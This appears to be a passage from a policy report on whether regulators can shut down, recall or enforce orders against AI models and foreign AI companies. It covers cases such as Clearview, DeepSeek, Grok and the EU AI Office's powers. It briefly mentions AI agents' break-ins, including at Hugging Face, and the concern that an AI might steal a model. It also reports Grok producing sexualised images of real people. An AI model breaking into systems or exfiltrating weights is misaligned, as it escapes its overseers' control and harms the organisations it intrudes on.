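A developer can shut down a model on its own service by no longer answering requests for it. AWS also sold Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic runs that service and so didn't need AWS to revoke access there (AWS, 2026). The developer can also restrict access selectively, for example by blocking one customer whose account it suspects of fraud.

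On Bedrock the developer depends on the host to shut a model down, but this caused little delay in June. Both companies wanted to comply, and if AWS had ignored the request, Lutnick could have written to AWS next. A developer and host seem more likely to disagree if the developer wants to withdraw a model for its own safety reasons while thousands of the host's customers rely on it. Their contract, whose terms aren't public, would then decide what happens.

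A private copy is harder to stop. Anthropic testified that it could not shut down Claude inside the Pentagon's systems, so a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped that copy. A developer also cannot shut down a disconnected model that a European government runs in its own building. If the developer finds a serious flaw, the government has to notice the warning and act on it.

Switching off a widely used model also disrupts its users' work, and a regulator would have to weigh that against the danger. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the June order because it stopped them from using the models to find and fix flaws, according to Baran. Some customers who had set their software to switch automatically to Anthropic's newest model might not have known which of their products used Fable 5 until it stopped.

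### Recalling weights that people have already copied

A carmaker that recalls a car usually knows how many it sold and can trace many of the owners, who bring their cars in to have the faulty part removed. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI *system* similarly, as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act doesn't separately define the recall of a *model*, and Article 93 contains nothing about copies of a model.

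Returning a file makes no sense, because the sender still has it. A recall of open weights can therefore only mean that the people who hold copies stop using or delete them. Suppose the Commission ordered Alibaba to recall a dangerous version of Qwen. Several different parties would have to act:

- Alibaba would remove the files from its own pages and stop offering the model on its own service.
- Online repositories such as Hugging Face would take down their copies, along with versions that other users had modified.
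- Cloud hosts would stop selling access to the model in the EU.
- Businesses such as the French bank would delete the files from their servers.

Alibaba controls only the first of these. It could ask the others to help, but it has no list of everyone who downloaded the model, and the bank might never see the notice. Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission couldn't use it to order the bank to delete anything if the bank was only a deployer. A national authority might be able to act against the bank's chatbot under other rules, but it would have to know which model the chatbot used.

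A developer may also be unable to use its licence to shut a model down. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models under the Apache licence, which irrevocably permits anyone who follows its terms to use them. Meta can end its Llama licence for a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model, but a user who has followed the terms doesn't have to delete it just because Meta wants them to.

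Repositories can automate part of the search for copies of a recalled model. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each uploaded file and block any file whose hash matches that of the recalled one. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so a copy that has been fine-tuned, or compressed to fit on a smaller computer, no longer matches. To find these copies, the repository would have to compare the weights more closely or rely on users' descriptions of their uploads.

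A developer that publishes a model's weights can lose the ability to withdraw them within a day. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic answers. Other people had already downloaded the model, and they put copies back online. Nobody treated WizardLM-2 as especially dangerous, so there was little pressure to remove those copies, but it's hard to see how even a determined effort could have found them all.

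A recall can still be worth ordering because most banks and hospitals would obey it, as would the large cloud hosts that many smaller companies depend on. It would also make the model harder to find, and running a very large model takes more hardware than most people own. But the people most likely to keep a copy are those who want it for the uses the government is trying to prevent.

The method the US government used in June would be even less suitable for open-weight models. American export regulations generally don't apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exception for Fable 5 because so many people used it. The argument fits open weights much better, since Fable 5's users never received a copy of the model. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked him whether unrestricted open-weight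 models had the same abilities as Fable 5. Anthropic's tests suggest that one of them, Kimi K2.7, did on the task in the Amazon report.

For an open-weight model, the best time to intervene is before the developer publishes it. Under the White House's voluntary framework, developers can show the US government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. That would give officials time to object to an American model while one company still held all the copies, but a Chinese developer has little reason to take part.

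## What happens when a regulator gives orders to a foreign AI company?

A regulator can fine a foreign company for disobeying an order, but courts in other countries generally refuse to enforce the fine. Whether the order works therefore depends largely on what the regulator can reach in its own country, including other companies that will act against the foreign one.

### Clearview AI: fines with nothing to seize

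Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied tens of billions of photos from the public internet. It sells police forces a tool that matches a picture of a face to other pictures of the same person. Several European privacy authorities decided that Clearview had no lawful basis for processing Europeans' faces. They ordered it to stop and to delete the data.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of it.

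Clearview told the Dutch authority that the GDPR didn't apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU, and that the decision was therefore unenforceable. Its claim about the GDPR is weak, since the law covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, but the decision has so far proved hard to enforce. The Dutch authority said it would look into making Clearview's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Both approaches rely on managers travelling to Europe, even if the company has no assets there.

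Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered outside the scope of British data protection law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that selling to a foreign state doesn't give a private company that state's exemption, and that Clearview's own processing was related to its customers' monitoring of people in Britain. The case then went back to the lower tribunal.

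The Upper Tribunal's reasoning could matter to an AI developer with no British customers if a foreign police force uses the developer's model to track people in Britain. But the reasoning widens only Britain's power to make rules, so if the ICO eventually wins, it will still have to collect from a company with no known British assets.

American law did more to change Clearview's business. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In Canada, Clearview stopped offering its service in 2020, during an investigation, but refused to delete the pictures of Canadians it already had.

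### DeepSeek: asking the app stores

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's privacy authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept that data. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, probably by DeepSeek's own choice, since the authority hadn't yet ordered anything. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. People who already had the app could still use it.

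Another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which also protects consumers, got further by asking for less. In June 2025 it opened a case because DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek had told the first regulator that it didn't operate in Italy, but it negotiated with the competition authority and gave binding commitments to improve its warnings. The authority then closed the case around the new year.

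South Korea got DeepSeek to change how it handled data. In February 2025 the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local agent, and suspended new downloads. The Korean privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy for Korea, and the app returned to app stores in late April.

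Berlin's privacy commissioner had less success. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app, and it did neither. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform must consider such a report promptly but doesn't have to agree with it, so two American companies were left to decide whether Germans could download a Chinese app. Neither announced a removal in the following months.

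App stores are a convenient place for regulators to intervene because two companies control most downloads to phones. But removing DeepSeek's app leaves its website available, and DeepSeek also publishes its weights. A German company that downloads them can avoid sending data to China, which addresses the Berlin commissioner's privacy complaint but would not address a complaint about safety.

### Grok: network blocks and local offices

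Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers posts on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users got it to turn photos of real women, and of some children, into sexualised images. Governments with very different powers reacted to the same fault within a few weeks.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments license their countries' internet providers, so they could block Grok without help from X or xAI. Malaysia's regulator had already written to both companies and complained that their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images after the fact.

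On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers stop dealing with a service. But it said it couldn't investigate how xAI's separate Grok app created illegal images, because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. In February the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X's Irish company and xAI. The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in early February as part of a criminal inquiry.

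X had already changed Grok by then. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, a change that applied to all users in every country. It also said that in countries where such images of real people are illegal, it would stop users from generating them. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February on the condition that it could block Grok again.

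It's hard to say which government deserves the credit. Indonesia and Malaysia had acted most forcefully, but they are smaller markets for X than Europe, where it faced large fines. California's attorney general had also announced an investigation, and public anger alone might have been enough. Journalists soon found that some versions of Grok would still produce similar images, so regulators had reason to continue after X's announcement, and Ofcom did.

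### X in Brazil: a sister company's money

The Brazilian case concerned posts on a social network, but a court could use the same methods against an AI service.

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and in August it closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with no local manager to hold responsible and fewer assets to seize. Moraes then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, which sells satellite internet access, reasoning that Elon Musk controlled both businesses. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X and set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

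As an internet provider, Starlink had to block X. It refused at first, then complied on 3 September. Later that month the court took about R$18 million from the two companies' bank accounts to pay X's fines, including roughly R$11 million from Starlink. X appointed a legal representative, blocked the user accounts as ordered and paid the remaining fines, and Brazilians could use X again from 8 October.

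Starlink's objection was serious, because Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders and hadn't disobeyed the orders to X. If courts can take one company's money to pay another's fine, investors lose much of the protection that separate companies are supposed to give them. The objection would be weaker today, because Starlink, X and Grok now belong to the same group. xAI took over X in 2025, and SpaceX, Starlink's parent company, took over xAI in February 2026.

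Few other developers have a sister company like this. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, and its cloud business, AWS, has data centres in São Paulo. But Amazon doesn't control Anthropic, so a Brazilian judge would struggle to treat AWS's money as Anthropic's.

### Why some companies obeyed

| Company and authority | What the authority could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview, EU privacy authorities | Nothing of value | No known payment |
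| DeepSeek, Italy's privacy authority | Little directly | App left the Italian stores |
| DeepSeek, Italy's consumer authority | Little directly | Clearer warnings |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | A local agent, and app stores | App paused, data handling changed, app returned |
| DeepSeek, Berlin | Apple and Google, by request only | No announced removal |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Internet providers | Image editing restricted, blocks lifted |
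| X, Brazil | Internet providers and Starlink's money | Accounts blocked, fines paid, service returned |

Access to the market mattered more than the size of the fine. Clearview had no European customers to lose, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia cut off Grok's users without fining its owners. Blocks also take effect quickly, because internet providers have no reason to risk their licences for a foreign chatbot.

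How hard an order was to obey also mattered. DeepSeek could add a warning or stop sending data to one company without changing the model, and X could restrict one feature of Grok. Clearview would have had to remove millions of Europeans from its database, even though a photo often doesn't show where a person lives. None of these companies is known to have retrained a model because of the order. If a regulator objects to the weights themselves, a foreign developer may find it cheaper to leave the market than to retrain the model.

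Italy's consumer authority is the main exception, since it got the company to make a change without blocking anything. The company presumably wanted to keep its Italian users and had little to gain from fighting over a warning. Similarly, when Italy's privacy authority objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy information and an age check.

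If Brazil's authorities objected to the French bank's chatbot, they could order internet providers to block it, and if the bank had a branch in São Paulo, they could fine the branch. The bank would probably stop serving Brazilians rather than pay for a different model, especially if Brazilians were a small part of its business.

### Can a regulator give orders for the whole world?

EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove links to some pages from the results for their name. In 2015 CNIL, France's privacy authority, told Google to remove these links from every version of its search engine. Google had removed them only from its European sites. It later also hid them from people searching from the same country as the person who had asked, but CNIL still wanted them removed everywhere and fined the company €100,000.

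The EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2019, in *Google v CNIL*, that EU law doesn't require worldwide removal. Google has to remove the links from all its EU versions and, if necessary, take steps that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding them through other versions. France's highest administrative court then cancelled the fine.

The ruling limits regulators less than it seems to, because the Court added that EU law doesn't forbid worldwide removal either. A national authority may therefore order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the Court confirmed that a national court may order the removal of illegal posts worldwide, within the limits of international law.

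An Australian judge was more cautious. In April 2024 the country's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid them from users in Australia, but the commissioner wanted them removed everywhere, because Australians could still see them with a VPN. In May the judge, Geoffrey Kennett, refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to block the videos worldwide. He reasoned that Australian law required X to take "reasonable" steps, and that letting one country's regulator decide what everyone in the world can watch went beyond that. The commissioner dropped the case in June, so no court decided the question after a full trial.

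In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide because the company was selling technology copied from a rival, Equustek. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States.

A developer can apply some AI safeguards in only one region. If the Commission required a new classifier for European customers, Anthropic could run it only on their requests. A change to the model's weights is harder to limit to one region. The corrected version might well go to everyone, like Anthropic's watermark, without any court approving a worldwide order.

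### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The AI Office's formal powers over general-purpose models start with requests for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, and requires the provider or its authorised representative to answer.

The European Commission's *Article 92* covers the tests that may follow. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers' access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. This is sensible, because a developer that knew the test questions could fix the model's answers to those questions and nothing else.

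In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence appears to show a breach.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is the same as for refusing a recall, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

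$$\frac{€15\ \text{million}}{0.03} = €500\ \text{million}$$

so the percentage applies to the biggest developers. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph calculates. He gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover, for providers that ignore questions or refuse access, but Article 101 has no such reduction. A misleading answer can cost as much as a breach of the safety rules.

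The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Other reported dates mostly refer to the announcements. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Commission didn't name them, but Virkkunen wrote that they were located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

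The European Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only a vague summary of their training data, or none. The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but hasn't said how many.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. A regulator can't see several of these things from a local server or an app store.

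Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. This fits the Commission's preference for informal dialogue. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. So a company that talks to the office voluntarily may avoid questions backed by fines, at least for a time.

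The Commission hasn't published any replies to the August requests. It also hasn't announced a fine under Article 101 over those requests or its later questions about the agents' break-ins. The Commission normally sends another request before fining a company that ignores the first, so a quick fine was unlikely.

The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach. Every formal request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission then has another five years to collect, with help from member states. Before it can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Enforcement of the DSA suggests how long the whole process can take. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

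Staffing could slow the AI Office further. The unit that uses the new powers has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, before the unit has tested any models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030. According to Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups also asked EU leaders in November to make sure the office can verify what developers tell it, for example about their computing power.

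The AI Office is in a much better position against OpenAI or Anthropic than the privacy authorities were against Clearview, because both companies have offices and many paying customers in Europe. It would have more trouble with a developer that only publishes weights from abroad. Such a developer might have no European revenue to protect, and its representative could resign. The Commission could still fine it, but might wait as long for the money as the Dutch authority has.

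### When the company's own government objects

The US government backs American technology companies against foreign regulators, and DeepSeek has no such ally in Europe. In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs and other measures against countries that impose what he called unfair fines and rules on these companies. In August he threatened to raise tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminate against them, and to limit exports of American chips to those countries. So a government that fined an American developer might find it harder to buy the chips for a domestic alternative.

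The Trump administration has acted on some of its threats. In July 2025 it sanctioned Moraes and added a 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian court orders to American social networks. It lifted the sanctions in December, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff didn't authorise any tariffs. After the Commission fined X, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions and named several, including Mistral. The State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the US, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the DSA.

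American companies can also get into trouble at home for obeying a foreign rule too broadly. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy European or British law could break US consumer law. He noted that a company might apply one foreign rule to everyone because that is simpler. A developer that must add a filter for Europeans therefore has some reason to limit it to them, even if it would make the model safer elsewhere.

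The Commission says its rules apply to every company doing business in the EU, whatever its nationality, and that Europe has a right to regulate what happens in its own market. It opened the Grok investigation a month after the visa bans, so the threats evidently didn't stop it, though outsiders can't tell whether they made it slower or more careful. The EU also renewed its push for global AI rules after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Uuk. Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

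Companies can resist in court as well. The American message board 4chan has no office in Britain, and in 2025 it ignored Ofcom's requests for information under the Online Safety Act. That August, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that Ofcom was trying to apply British law to Americans in America and that its demands violated the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In October, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering, plus £100 for each further day without an answer, up to 60 days. In March 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for failing to keep children away from pornography.

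Ofcom replied that the Act covers any service with enough links to Britain, wherever its owner is, and only requires the service to protect people in Britain. In the American case, Ofcom argued that it was immune as a public body of a foreign state. Both sides could be partly right, since an American court can refuse to help Ofcom collect the money even if the Act validly covers 4chan's British visitors.

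If 4chan never pays, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom has also closed investigations when foreign sites blocked British visitors, which leaves those sites unchanged for everyone else.
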